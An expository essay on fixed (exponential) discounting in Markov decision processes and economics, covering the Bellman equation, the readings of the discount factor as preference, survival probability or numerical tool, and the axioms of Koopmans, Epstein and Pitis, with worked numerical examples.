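# Fixed discounting in sequential decisions: value judgement or numerical convenience, and what it can express

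## Discounted sums and three readings of the discount factor

A discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number by which a model multiplies the value of a benefit for each time step of delay. It is usually between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit of 10 units at the next step counts as 9 now, and the same benefit two steps away counts as 8.1. Economists use discount factors to compare plans for saving and spending, operations researchers to compare ways of running a machine or a warehouse, and computer scientists to state the goal of a learning program. Most of this work uses fixed discounting, which economists call exponential discounting. The same γ applies at every step, in every situation and after every action, so a benefit t steps away has weight γᵗ.

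The meaning of the discount factor is disputed. It may represent how much somebody cares about later benefits, or a fact about the world, such as the risk that the benefits never arrive. Or it may only keep infinite sums finite and algorithms stable.

### States, actions and discounted sums

The standard setting for the dispute is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, a decision-maker, called an agent, is in one of a set of states, such as a position on a map or the age of a machine. The agent, which can be a person, a firm or a program, chooses an action, receives a reward in the form of a single number, and moves to a next state. The reward and the probabilities of each next state depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A reward with this property is called a Markov reward. An MDP consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards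 and a fixed γ. A task that ends also fits this definition if one adds a final state that repeats forever and gives zero reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

In the formal version that Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, rewards have a bound and γ is at least 0 and strictly below 1. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected discounted sum

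V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …],

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and E the average over all chance events. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the sum is finite. That total is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Values near 1 are therefore delicate: as Pitis points out, a move from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant reward by more than a tenth. Nor does γ mean anything apart from the length of a step. A factor of 0.99 per year leaves a benefit one year away with 99 per cent of its weight, while 0.99 per day leaves it with less than 3 per cent.

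Every reward after the first carries at least one factor γ, which one can take outside a bracket: r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …). The bracket is the discounted sum as it stands one step later. For the best policy this gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s,a) + γ · E V(s′) ].

Here s is the current state, R(s,a) is the reward for action a in that state, and s′ is the next state. An agent that knows the values of the states it can reach next does not need an explicit plan for the infinite future. It can compare actions by looking one step ahead, because the value of each next state already accounts for all later rewards.

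An MDP assigns a number to every policy, and these numbers rank the policies. Decision theorists usually start with a ranking that somebody already has. A utility function U represents a person's preference order if U(p) is greater than U(q) exactly when the person prefers p to q. The representation is ordinal if only the order matters, in which case any increasing transformation of U works equally well and the size of the differences has no meaning. A cardinal representation allows only a change of zero point and unit, from U to aU + b with a > 0. The expected-utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives a cardinal utility function for preferences over lotteries that meet certain conditions.

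Discounted sums need cardinal numbers too. Suppose one plan gives satisfactions of 3 and 3 in two successive periods, and another gives 5 and 0. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 5.7 and 5, so the first plan ranks higher. Squaring the satisfactions keeps the order of the single outcomes (5 above 3 above 0), but the totals become 17.1 and 25, so the second plan ranks higher. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) makes the general point that an ordinal utility within each period could not support a discounted sum. So to claim that a discount factor represents someone's preferences is to claim that rewards on a fixed scale and a single γ can together reproduce the person's whole ranking.

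### Two loops

A small example shows how much can hang on γ. An agent stands at a fork, picks one of two loops and stays in it for ever. Loop A pays 1, then 0, then 1, then 0, and so on. Loop B pays 0, then 2, then 0, then 2. The values are

A: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²)

B: 2γ + 2γ³ + 2γ⁵ + … = 2γ/(1−γ²).

The recursion behind the Bellman equation gives the same results. Each loop returns the agent to its starting point after two steps, so A's value satisfies V = 1 + γ²V and B's satisfies V = 2γ + γ²V. Solving these gives 1/(1 − γ²) for A and 2γ/(1 − γ²) for B, so loop A is better for any γ below 0.5 and loop B for any γ above it.

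| γ | Value of loop A | Value of loop B | Better loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.66 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | equal |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.47 | B |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99.50 | B |

The average reward, meaning the long-run reward per step, is 0.5 in loop A and 1 in loop B whatever γ is. But no finite initial stretch affects it, so an agent that sat idle for a million steps before entering loop B would still average 1. Undiscounted totals don't help compare the loops, because both grow without limit.

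*Reinforcement Learning Tutorial 7, Week 8* (Andreadis and Herrmann, 2025), from the University of Edinburgh, presents a similar choice, taken from a 1993 paper by Schwartz. A robot can go to a nearby printer, which is acceptable, or to a distant mail room, which is better. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial, favours the printer when γ is low and takes longer to learn as γ approaches 1. So γ affects both which answer counts as correct and how quickly the algorithm finds an answer.

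### A value, a fact or a tool

Suppose an agent in the two-loop problem uses γ = 0.4 and enters loop A. A critic objects that loop B gives twice as much reward per step. The strength of the objection depends on what the 0.4 represents.

The discount factor γ may stand for a preference. The agent, or the person on whose behalf it acts, would rather have 1 now than 2 at the next step, and on this view that preference needs no correction. Economists commonly treat the discount factor this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a basic part of a person's preferences, as their tastes are, that encodes a willingness to trade present for future consumption. But people can care less about a future benefit for many reasons, so *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) distinguishes two terms. Time discounting covers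 any reason for giving a later consequence less weight, including uncertainty and changing tastes. Time preference is the narrower preference for immediate over delayed utility. The value reading of γ concerns pure time preference, where a benefit gets less weight only because it comes later.

The 0.4 may instead be the chance, after each step, that the loops continue to pay. An agent with no impatience would then enter loop A, since the later rewards will probably never come. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares theories of delay in biology, economics and machine learning, notes that researchers often interpret γ as this per-step probability that the interaction continues, with 1−γ as the hazard of termination. An interest rate r is another fact that can fix a discount factor, at least for sums of money, through γ = 1/(1+r). Unlike a pure time preference, a discount factor based on such facts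 must change with the evidence. If inspection showed that the loops fail only once in a hundred steps, the agent would have to move to γ = 0.99 and choose loop B, whereas somebody who simply prefers earlier rewards could accept the same finding and stay with loop A.

A programmer may instead have chosen 0.4 for numerical convenience, in which case it represents nothing in the agent's concerns or in the loops. Textbooks offer this motive alongside the others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first describes a low γ as short-sighted and a high one as more attentive to the future, and then lists the mathematical advantages. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the sum is finite. The Bellman equation, used as a rule for improving a guess at the values, also becomes a contraction, which means that each update brings any two guesses closer together. On this reading the critic has a strong case,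 because the program treats 1 now as worth more than 2 at the next step, which the programmer never meant to say.

In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) regard the usual discount factor as an arbitrary parameter with "little meaning in an engineering context", though they allow for exceptions. They propose minimising a true cost, such as time or energy, and keeping the total finite by ending the task when the agent reaches its goal. This works well for a robot crossing a room, but it is less clear that it can be used for the two loops, where there is no goal to reach.

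*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives all three motives for discounting: it encodes time preferences, models unknown termination times, and reduces error and variance in learning. These motives are compatible, but they may call for different discount factors. Suppose a designer's time preference is 0.999 per step, the device survives each step with probability 0.99, and the learning algorithm is stable only with a discount factor below 0.95. Multiplying the time preference by the survival probability gives a discount factor of about 0.989. The 0.95 limit comes from the algorithm and has no bearing on which policy the designer should want.

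### Judging policies and searching for them

In reinforcement learning, programs learn which actions to take from the rewards they receive. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) distinguishes an evaluation discount factor, which belongs to the task, from a "guidance" discount factor, or solver discount, which the algorithm uses and which may be lower. A programmer might lower the solver discount when data are scarce. Estimates of distant rewards are then noisy, so an algorithm that gives more weight to near rewards can find a better policy, even when judged by the higher evaluation discount.

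In the two-loop problem, let the evaluation discount be 0.99. A solver that uses 0.6 chooses loop B, just as a solver that uses 0.99 would, so the lower discount loses no value. A solver that uses 0.4 chooses loop A and gets 50.25 when 99.50 was available. A low solver discount is therefore not an error in itself, and the policy it produces has to be judged by the evaluation discount. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) uses separate labels for the γ that produced a policy and the γ that measures its value. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which builds on 2015 work by Nan Jiang and colleagues, likewise has an evaluation environment with the task's γ and a planning environment with a smaller one.

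Terminology varies. Andreadis and Herrmann, summarising the same work by Jiang, use "evaluation" for the smaller discount that the program trains with, which is the reverse of the usage in Amit and colleagues. Their tutorial also asks students whether γ is part of the problem or a setting of the training procedure, and the model answer is "arguably, both". γ has to be part of the problem because without it the problem does not determine which policy is best, but a programmer may get a better policy by training with a different γ. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the discount factor ideally comes from the task, but that programmers who train large neural networks often lower it for stability, even where the objective contains no discounting.

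Time preference and continuation probability belong in the evaluation discount, while faster convergence and less noise are reasons for choosing a solver discount. The wish for finite sums is harder to classify. Both loops have infinite undiscounted totals, so ranking them by a single number requires changing the objective, whether by discounting, averaging or some other method. Mathematical convenience then becomes part of the standard for judging policies, and the charge of arbitrariness is most serious there. The charge mostly doesn't apply to a solver discount, because nobody needs to claim that a solver discount expresses anything.

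### How the ambiguity arose

Economists had several explanations of impatience before they had a formula for it. The Scottish economist John Rae, whose 1834 book Frederick and colleagues treat as the start of the subject, attributed some of it to the uncertainty of life, which he thought made sailors and soldiers spendthrift, and some to the excitement of pleasures close at hand. The first cause lies in a person's circumstances and the second in their psychology. In 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson published the model now known as discounted utility, which combined all such motives into one parameter, the discount rate ρ. In discrete time, the model values a plan by the sum of u(cₖ)/(1+ρ)ᵏ, where cₖ is consumption k periods ahead and u is the satisfaction it brings. The discount factor γ is 1/(1+ρ).

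Fievet shows that Samuelson aimed to measure utility, and that discounting came in as a by-product. In his thought experiment, a person receives a sum of money, spends it over a fixed period, and earns interest at rate r on whatever remains. If the person maximises total discounted utility, with π as the continuous-time discount rate, then the extra satisfaction from one more unit of spending at time t must be proportional to e^((π−r)t). An observer who knows π and r can therefore work back from the pattern of spending to the shape of the utility function. The observer can also find π by looking for the interest rate at which the person spends evenly throughout, because the exponent is zero when r equals π. Samuelson assumed a constant π "for simplicity".

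Samuelson wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this form, and that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". Economists nevertheless soon used the model both to describe behaviour and to judge public policy, for example in cost-benefit analysis. Its prestige grew further when Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms in 1960.

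The computational tradition has a separate origin. Bellman developed dynamic programming in the 1950s from the observation that an optimal solution must consist of optimal parts. According to Pitis, his 1957 paper on Markov decision processes (MDPs) arose from a problem about replacing equipment, and Andreadis and Herrmann report that its definition did not include the discount factor. When reinforcement learning adopted Bellman's equations, infinite horizons with a fixed γ became the usual formulation, largely for practical reasons. Pitis cites the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, where the attraction of the MDP is that it permits "precise theoretical statements". Computer scientists thus inherited the discount factor as a convenient setting, although it still functions as a preference in their programs. Economists had inherited it as a parameter of preference, even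 though its author had disclaimed any such authority for it.

This raises two questions. The first is whether a value, a fact or mathematical convenience can justify a fixed γ as the evaluation discount, and under what conditions. The second is which preferences a fixed γ can express. This question would remain even if everyone agreed on a justification, because a person may have excellent reasons to give later benefits less weight and still hold preferences that no single constant can reproduce. Pitis observes that the fixed-γ model has done well on tasks with clear objectives, such as games, but that nobody had established that it was suitable as a general model of what people want.

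## Assumptions about time that single out a constant discount factor

A discounted sum ranks futures by their streams of rewards. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started with a ranking of futures, set out a few simple conditions on it, and derived the form that its utility function must take. He was studying the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that people prefer to bring their satisfactions forward in time. According to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, he took his method from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who had done the same for lotteries. In Koopmans's setting, however, every future is certain, so the conditions concern only the treatment of time.

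A stream x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) lists what a person gets in each period, for ever. The notation (a, x) stands for the stream that starts with outcome a and then runs through x, with everything in x one period later. U is an ordinal utility function that represents the person's ranking of streams. In slightly simplified form, Koopmans's five postulates are these:

1. Continuity. Small changes to a stream make only small changes to its utility. For every x and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |U(y) − U(x)| < ε whenever y differs from x by less than δ in every period.
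2. Sensitivity. The first period matters at least sometimes: U(a, x) ≠ U(b, x) for some outcomes a and b and some stream x.
3. Limited independence. What follows does not affect the ranking of first outcomes, so U(a, x) ≥ U(b, x) implies U(a, y) ≥ U(b, y). Nor does the first outcome affect the ranking of what follows, so U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y) implies U(b, x) ≥ U(b, y).
4. Stationarity. Putting the same first outcome in front of two streams never changes which is preferred: U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y) exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y).
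5. Best and worst streams. Some stream is at least as good as every other, and some stream is at least as bad.

Stationarity is the main assumption that singles out a constant discount factor. In HET Website's example, a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31, because the later choice is the same as the earlier one except for thirty identical periods before it. In *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) write that they know of no other preference condition that is so easy to grasp and has such strong implications. They also regard it as the model's most critical empirical condition, since observed violations prompted the models of hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount per period varies with the delay.

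Sensitivity rules out ranking streams by their long-run average reward, because the first outcome cannot change that average. Such a ranking still satisfies stationarity.

### A one-step recursion

The postulates make it possible to evaluate a stream from its first outcome and a single number for everything afterwards. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, give a short proof. Choose any reference stream z and define u(a) = U(a, z), the utility of starting with a and continuing with z. If u(a) = u(b), limited independence implies that U(a, x) = U(b, x) for every other continuation x as well. The first outcome therefore affects total utility only through the number u(a). If two continuations x and y have the same utility, stationarity implies that U(a, x) = U(a, y), so the continuation affects total utility only through U(x). Some function V must then combine the two numbers:

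U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V( u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …) ).

Economists call V an aggregator. The Bellman equation has the same structure, with V(u, U) = u + γU, and a planner who knows V can use the same one-step-ahead method. But the five postulates allow many other aggregators, most of which have no constant discount factor.

Even so, Koopmans showed that the postulates logically imply impatience for broad classes of streams. He tested for impatience by exchanging the first two outcomes of a stream. If the first gives more immediate satisfaction than the second, an impatient person prefers the original order. The postulates guarantee this preference for certain combinations of the two outcomes and the utility of what follows. Becker and Boyd recount that the result surprised Koopmans, because economists since Böhm-Bawerk had treated impatience as a psychological trait that one has to observe.

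Another of his results helps explain this. Repeatedly inserting a block of outcomes, such as a week's consumption, at the front of a fixed stream makes the utility of the whole approach that of the block repeated forever, whatever the fixed stream contains. The fixed stream loses its influence as it moves further back, although no postulate refers to distance in time.

### Full independence and the constant ratio

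In 1972 Koopmans added a further condition, which Becker and Boyd call extended independence. Preferences over the first two outcomes must not depend on anything from the third period onwards:

U(a, b, x) ≥ U(c, d, x) exactly when U(a, b, y) ≥ U(c, d, y).

Suppose a person must choose between having steak one evening and soup the next, or having fish on both evenings. Their choice must not depend on the menu for the rest of the week. Limited independence does not guarantee this, because it fixes the ranking of single first outcomes but leaves open how the person trades the first period against the second.

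With the extra condition, the discounted sum follows in a few steps, which Bleichrodt and colleagues set out. Extended independence concerns periods 1 and 2. Put a common outcome in front, and stationarity carries the condition over to periods 2 and 3, then to 3 and 4, and so on. Stationarity, holding for every common first outcome, also makes the ranking of what happens from any period onwards independent of what came before. A theorem of William Gorman about overlapping groups of this kind then makes every group of periods independent of all the others, and the utility additive. For a stream that settles on a constant outcome c after period T, the utility is

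U = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + v_T(x_T) + R_T(c),

where R_T(c) is the contribution of the constant tail. So far the functions v₁, v₂ and so on could be quite unrelated. The fifth period might obey different tastes from the second.

Now put the same outcome in front of every stream. Each xₜ moves back one period, so apart from a constant the new utilities are v₂(x₁) + v₃(x₂) + … . By stationarity these sums rank the streams exactly as v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … did. But two additive utilities that represent the same ranking can differ only by a common positive multiplier, once each function has its zero at the same reference outcome. Call the multiplier γ. Then v₂ = γv₁ and v₃ = γv₂, and with u for v₁ the utility becomes

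u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + … .

Stationarity makes the ratio constant because it requires the same trade-off between every pair of consecutive periods. Suppose a gain of 0.9 in the first period exactly makes up for a loss of 1 in the second. Putting a common outcome in front delays both by one period but doesn't change the preference, so a gain of 0.9 in the second period must also make up for a loss of 1 in the third. A unit of satisfaction in the third period is therefore worth 0.9 in the second and 0.81 in the first.

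The ranking determines γ uniquely and u up to a change of zero and unit. So an ordinal ranking of whole streams produces the cardinal utility within each period that a discounted sum needs. Nobody has to measure the intensity of satisfactions beforehand, because the person's trade-offs between periods already contain that information.

### Why the ratio is below 1

Nothing in the derivation so far stops γ from being 1 or 2. The constant tails settle the matter. Let R(c) be the value of receiving c for ever. It consists of one period of c followed by the same constant stream one period later, so

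R(c) = u(c) + γR(c).

If γ were 1, u(c) would have to be 0 for every c, so the first outcome would never matter, which contradicts sensitivity. For any other γ, R(c) = u(c)/(1 − γ).

For γ above 1 this expression gives peculiar results. Let cake have u = 1 and bread u = 0, and let γ = 2. Bread for ever is worth 0. Cake for T days followed by bread for ever is worth 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2ᵀ − 1, but cake for ever is worth 1/(1 − 2) = −1. The person therefore prefers any finite run of cake to bread for ever, but prefers bread for ever to cake for ever. Bleichrodt and colleagues, who use this illustration, point out that the ranking is consistent and satisfies all their conditions except monotonicity, which requires that a stream that is better in every period be better overall. The ranking also has no best stream, because 2ᵀ − 1 grows without limit, so it conflicts with the fifth postulate.

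Impatience thus follows from the theorem's conditions, which is somewhat odd, because someone could accept each condition and still believe that mere delay does not matter. They would then have to choose which belief to give up. The volume *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes this as a dilemma, since no utility function over all consumption paths is neutral about timing and also satisfies the other postulates. It mentions a way out from the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 compared only an eligible set of paths and left aside others that are clearly inferior. Koopmans may not have welcomed his theorem as a defence of discounting. The economist Tapan Mitra, quoted in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, judged from Koopmans's later writings that he was "quite uncomfortable with the result".

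How much of the conclusion is built into the continuity postulate depends on when two streams count as close. Suppose one stream pays 1 for ever and another pays 1 until period n and nothing afterwards. On one definition, streams are close if their payoffs are close in each period taken separately, so the second stream approaches the first as n grows. Continuity in this sense, called continuity in the product topology, amounts to assuming that the distant future hardly matters. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) works out the implications for impatience, including an impossibility result for equal treatment of all periods.

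Koopmans used the other definition, in which the distance between two streams is the largest difference in any single period. The two streams above then stay a distance of 1 apart however large n is, so continuity allows a person to care about the remote future. Suppose a person scores a stream by its discounted sum, with γ = 0.5, plus its long-run average. This score is continuous, because small changes in every period change it only slightly. A payment of 3.5 now and nothing later scores 3.5, while a payment of 1 for ever scores 2 + 1 = 3, so the person prefers the single payment. If both streams are delayed by one period with no payment, the single payment scores 1.75 and the steady one scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the preference reverses. Stationarity rules out this reversal, which occurs because the delay halves the discounted part of the score but leaves the average unchanged.

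Koopmans did not foresee that his continuity condition also restricts u. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that u must be bounded if a person ranks every possible stream and utility is continuous in Koopmans's sense. If u were unbounded, one could choose outcomes so good that the discounted satisfaction in every period exceeds 1, giving an infinite total. The streams with infinite totals would all rank above those with finite totals, and continuity rules out such a break. To avoid this problem, they rank fewer streams, admitting one only if it is equivalent to some constant stream and if its sufficiently distant part does not affect preference much, a condition they call tail robustness.

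The restriction matters in practice when consumption grows. Suppose consumption can grow by 3 per cent a year and satisfaction is proportional to consumption. The discounted sum along that path is finite only if γ × 1.03 is below 1, so γ = 0.98 is too high. If satisfaction instead rises with the square root of consumption, γ = 0.98 is low enough. Assuming that the remote future fades therefore means assuming something about which futures are possible, as well as about γ.

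### Preferences that change with the date

All these conditions concern one ranking made at one date. Dynamic consistency compares rankings made at different dates. It requires that a plan preferred now for a later choice still be preferred when that choice arrives. The two requirements coincide for a person who uses the same ranking every day, always counting from that day. If such a person meets the conditions, she prefers (a, x) to (a, y) today exactly when she will prefer x to y tomorrow, after receiving a. But the ranking can change between dates, because people's tastes change and offices pass to new holders.

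Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, asks what can justify a fixed schedule of discount rates when utility changes. In his model, each decision-maker applies their own current utility function to the whole future, while the discount factor for each length of delay stays the same. To compare the weights of two time intervals, one starts with two streams that the decision-maker ranks equally. The first stream contains an outcome in the earlier interval, and the second contains the same outcome in the later interval. One then replaces that outcome in both streams with the same better outcome. If the first stream now ranks higher, the earlier interval has more weight. The procedure cancels out the utility function, so decision-makers with opposite tastes who use the same discount schedule must agree on these comparisons.

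Webb proves that a fixed schedule requires such comparisons to stay the same when one moves both intervals and the date of decision by the same amount. A constant rate imposes the stronger requirement that a comparison between two fixed calendar intervals come out the same whether one makes it this year or next. A constant γ meets this requirement because the passing of a year multiplies both weights by the same number. United States guidance, which uses a constant 2 per cent a year, meets it. British guidance violates it because the rate falls from 3.5 per cent for delays of up to 30 years to 3 per cent up to 75 years and 2.5 per cent beyond that. A constant discount factor therefore does not depend on stable tastes, which makes the argument for it more robust than Koopmans's single ranking would suggest.

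### Discounts that depend on the outcome

Extended independence is the condition that reduces the general recursion to a discounted sum, so it matters what preferences look like without it. In the 1960s Hirofumi Uzawa proposed a model, in continuous time, in which a person's consumption affects how much they discount what follows. A discrete version is

U(x₁, x₂, …) = u(x₁) + β(x₁) · U(x₂, x₃, …),

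where β(x₁) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the outcome just received. Stationarity holds, since putting the same outcome a in front of two streams multiplies both utilities by the same β(a) and adds the same u(a).

In this example, outcome H has u = 2 and β = 0.5, L has u = 1 and β = 0.9, and Z has u = 0 and β = 0.5. H gives the most satisfaction now but halves the weight of everything after it. If W is the utility of what follows the first two periods, H followed by L is worth 2 + 0.5(1 + 0.9W) = 2.5 + 0.45W, and L twice is worth 1 + 0.9(1 + 0.9W) = 1.9 + 0.81W.

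| What follows for ever | W | H, then L | L, then L | Better start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 2.50 | 1.90 | H, then L |
| H | 4 | 4.30 | 5.14 | L, then L |

If nothing of value follows, the person loses little by taking H and prefers it for the extra immediate satisfaction. If a good future follows, taking H halves the weight of that future, and this loss outweighs the extra satisfaction. No fixed discount factor can reproduce both preferences, whatever satisfactions one assigns to H, L and Z, because a fixed γ adds the same γ²W to both starts.

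The example violates more than extended independence. Starting with H is worth 2 + 0.5W and starting with L is worth 1 + 0.9W, where W now covers everything after the first period, so even the ranking of single first outcomes changes when W passes 2.5. Koopmans's 1960 postulates already exclude such a person, but they do not exclude every preference of this type. Becker and Boyd discuss a version, due to Larry Epstein and J. Allan Hynes, in which u(x) = −β(x), so consumption affects utility only through the discount. Take a good outcome with β = 0.5, a fair one with β = 0.6 and a poor one with β = 0.8. All utilities are negative, so a lower β is better whatever follows, and limited independence holds.

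Starting with good and then poor is worth −0.9 + 0.4W, and starting with fair twice is worth −0.96 + 0.36W. If the good outcome follows forever, W is −1 and the totals are −1.30 and −1.32, so good then poor is better. If the poor outcome follows forever, W is −4 and the totals are −2.50 and −2.40, so fair twice is better. This person can satisfy all five of the original postulates and still have no constant discount factor. A constant discount factor requires the further assumption that the trade-off between today and tomorrow does not depend on what comes after.

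Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, derives the general form with u and β from axioms on lotteries over streams, where each β(x) must be below 1. He then shows that β is the same for every outcome if preferences over the first two periods are also assumed not to depend on later ones. He remarks that this added assumption may look mild but that the two models differ severely.

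Economists had reasons to want the weaker model. As Becker and Boyd explain, a consumer with a constant γ who faces a fixed interest rate will try to save or borrow without limit, unless the rate of impatience happens to equal the interest rate. In a model with several households, the most patient one ends up owning all the capital, while the others spend their wages servicing debt. If impatience varies with consumption, a household can become less eager to save as it grows richer, and settle at a moderate level of wealth.

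That requires impatience to rise with consumption, though Epstein admits that the opposite assumption is equally reasonable on the face of it. He argues for rising impatience on the grounds that the economy would otherwise tend to have several steady states, some of them unstable. A modeller might prefer the assumption for this reason, but it is not evidence about what people want.

If the discount varies with the outcome, it is less clear what impatience means. In 1964, Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson proposed a measure called time perspective, which compares the difference in utility between two streams before and after the same outcome is added to the front of both. A utility function has weak time perspective if the difference does not grow, and strong time perspective if it shrinks. For a discounted sum, the difference shrinks by the factor γ, so time perspective extends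 the condition that γ is below 1 to utility functions that have no γ.

However, differences in utility depend on the scale, and the postulates fix only the preference order. According to Becker and Boyd, the three economists could prove only that preferences of Koopmans's kind always have at least one utility scale with weak time perspective. HET Website infers discounting from this property, on the intuition that two streams that share a first period must differ less than two that do not. That intuition is close to assuming the conclusion, and the derivation through additive utility does not require it.

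The three economists also supplied an aggregator whose impatience grows with consumption:

V(c, U) = (1/θ) log(1 + ac^k + bU),

where c is present consumption, U is the utility of what follows, and θ, a, b and k are positive constants. A small gain in later utility raises present utility by b/(θ(1 + ac^k + bU)) times as much. This ratio does the job of γ, and it falls as either present consumption or later utility rises. No explicit formula exists for the utility of a whole stream under this rule, but a planner who works one step at a time does not need one.

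### Habit, variety and what counts as an outcome

Critics of independence usually cite more ordinary cases. Suppose someone who has had pizza tonight would rather have soup tomorrow, and after soup would rather have pizza. A discounted sum cannot represent both preferences, because the first requires u to be higher for soup than for pizza and the second requires it to be lower. Becker and Boyd trace objections of this kind through the literature. Irving Fisher held in 1930 that the rate of time preference should depend on the size and shape of the whole consumption profile. John Hicks argued in 1965 that consumption in neighbouring periods is complementary, so what a person would give up now for more in a later period should depend on plans for the periods on either side of that later one. In 1984 Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey saw no reason to study the additive model except that it is easy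 to work with.

Outcome-dependent discounting does not cover the pizza case. In the models of Uzawa and Epstein, the past never changes how a person ranks possible futures, but someone who wants variety or has acquired an expensive habit ranks them differently because of what came before. Such a person's preferences violate limited independence, so neither the recursion nor the constant factor holds. One alternative, Mukul Majumdar's 1975 utility function, lets the satisfaction in each period depend on everything consumed up to then.

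The issue has received little attention in applied work. Bleichrodt and Gafni (1996) observed that economists who evaluate health programmes argued mainly about which rate to use, and seldom about whether a constant rate was appropriate. In the model's favour, many complementarities are brief. If a period is a year, the order of a week's dinners falls within a single outcome, so independence between years is much easier to accept. Yearly periods help very little, however, with a habit that lasts for decades.

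A more general reply is to redefine the outcomes. "Pizza after pizza" and "pizza after soup" become different outcomes with different values of u, and the contradiction disappears. In a Markov decision process, this means adding the previous dinner to the state, which makes the reward Markov again, so a fixed γ can apply. This is often a sensible way to build a model, but it works less well as a defence of the axioms, because the derivation needs outcomes to combine freely across periods. It must be possible to change the first outcome while keeping the rest of the stream as it is. If tomorrow's outcome is "pizza after soup", replacing today's soup with pizza also changes tomorrow's outcome.

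The redefinition is also too permissive, because letting each outcome include its past allows a fixed discount factor to represent even the preferences over H, L and Z, which it was supposed to be unable to represent. With γ = 0.9, for example, the modeller can multiply the satisfaction in all later periods by 0.5/0.9 after every H or Z. An L that follows one H then counts for about 0.56 instead of 1, and the discounted sum agrees exactly with the original utility. A γ of 0.95 or 0.99 would also work, with different multipliers. When outcomes may contain the whole past, the person's ranking therefore no longer determines γ, and the modeller can choose it for convenience.

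## Preferences under uncertainty and discounting that varies with state and action

Koopmans ranked streams of certain outcomes, but an agent in a Markov decision process faces chance events and has to choose again after each one. Pitis assumes that preferences over these uncertain futures meet the expected-utility conditions and stay consistent from one step to the next. He derives a recursion like Bellman's, except that the discount factor may depend on the current state and action. Fixed discounting satisfies his axioms, but so do many preferences with no single γ.

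### Prospects as the objects of preference

Before stating any axioms, we have to decide what the agent ranks. One candidate is the trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. Pitis objects that a trajectory omits dangers that did not materialise. Suppose a driver speeds home on an icy road and arrives safely. This trip may rank above a slow one if we judge only what happened, but below it if we consider what could have happened. Assessing the risk would also require knowing how the driver would have handled a skid, which the trajectory doesn't show because no skid occurred.

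Preferences could also be defined over policies, but which of two policies is better can depend on where the agent starts. If a process has two regions with no route between them, the first policy may be better in one region and the second in the other, in which case the agent has no single preference between the policies.

Pitis therefore defines a prospect as a pair (s, Π), where s is the starting state and Π is the policy the agent follows from there. The policy may depend on everything that has happened since the start, and it may choose at random. No chance event has been resolved yet, so the prospect of speeding home includes the possibility of skidding. Pitis also has to assume what he calls Markov preference, which means that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or on earlier history. Otherwise the agent could prefer (s, Π) to (s, Ω), where Ω is another policy, after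 one history and the reverse after another.

### Seven axioms

Let p, q and r be lotteries over prospects, and let p ≻ q mean that the agent strictly prefers p to q. The mixture αp + (1−α)r gives p with probability α and r otherwise. T(s,a) is the lottery over next states after action a in state s, and aΠ is the policy that takes a first and then follows Π. The axioms are these:

1. Asymmetry. If p ≻ q, then not q ≻ p.
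2. Negative transitivity. If neither p ≻ q nor q ≻ r holds, then p ≻ r does not hold either.
3. Independence. If p ≻ q and α is above 0 and at most 1, then αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r.
4. Continuity. If p ≻ q ≻ r, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 with αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r.
5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions. If Π and Ω produce the same process from s, the agent is indifferent between (s, Π) and (s, Ω).
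6. Dynamic consistency. (s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) exactly when (T(s,a), Π) ≻ (T(s,a), Ω).
7. Horizon continuity. Let ΠₙΩ be the policy that follows Π for n steps and Ω afterwards. Then U(s, ΠₙΩ) approaches U(s, Π) as n grows.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility conditions. They guarantee a cardinal utility U over prospects such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected U. Pitis argues for asymmetry but adopts the other three without argument.

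The fifth axiom rules out a preference between two chess policies that differ only in their move in a position neither can reach. It also gives U(s, aΠ) a definite value, because the first-step rule's choices in states other than s do not affect that value.

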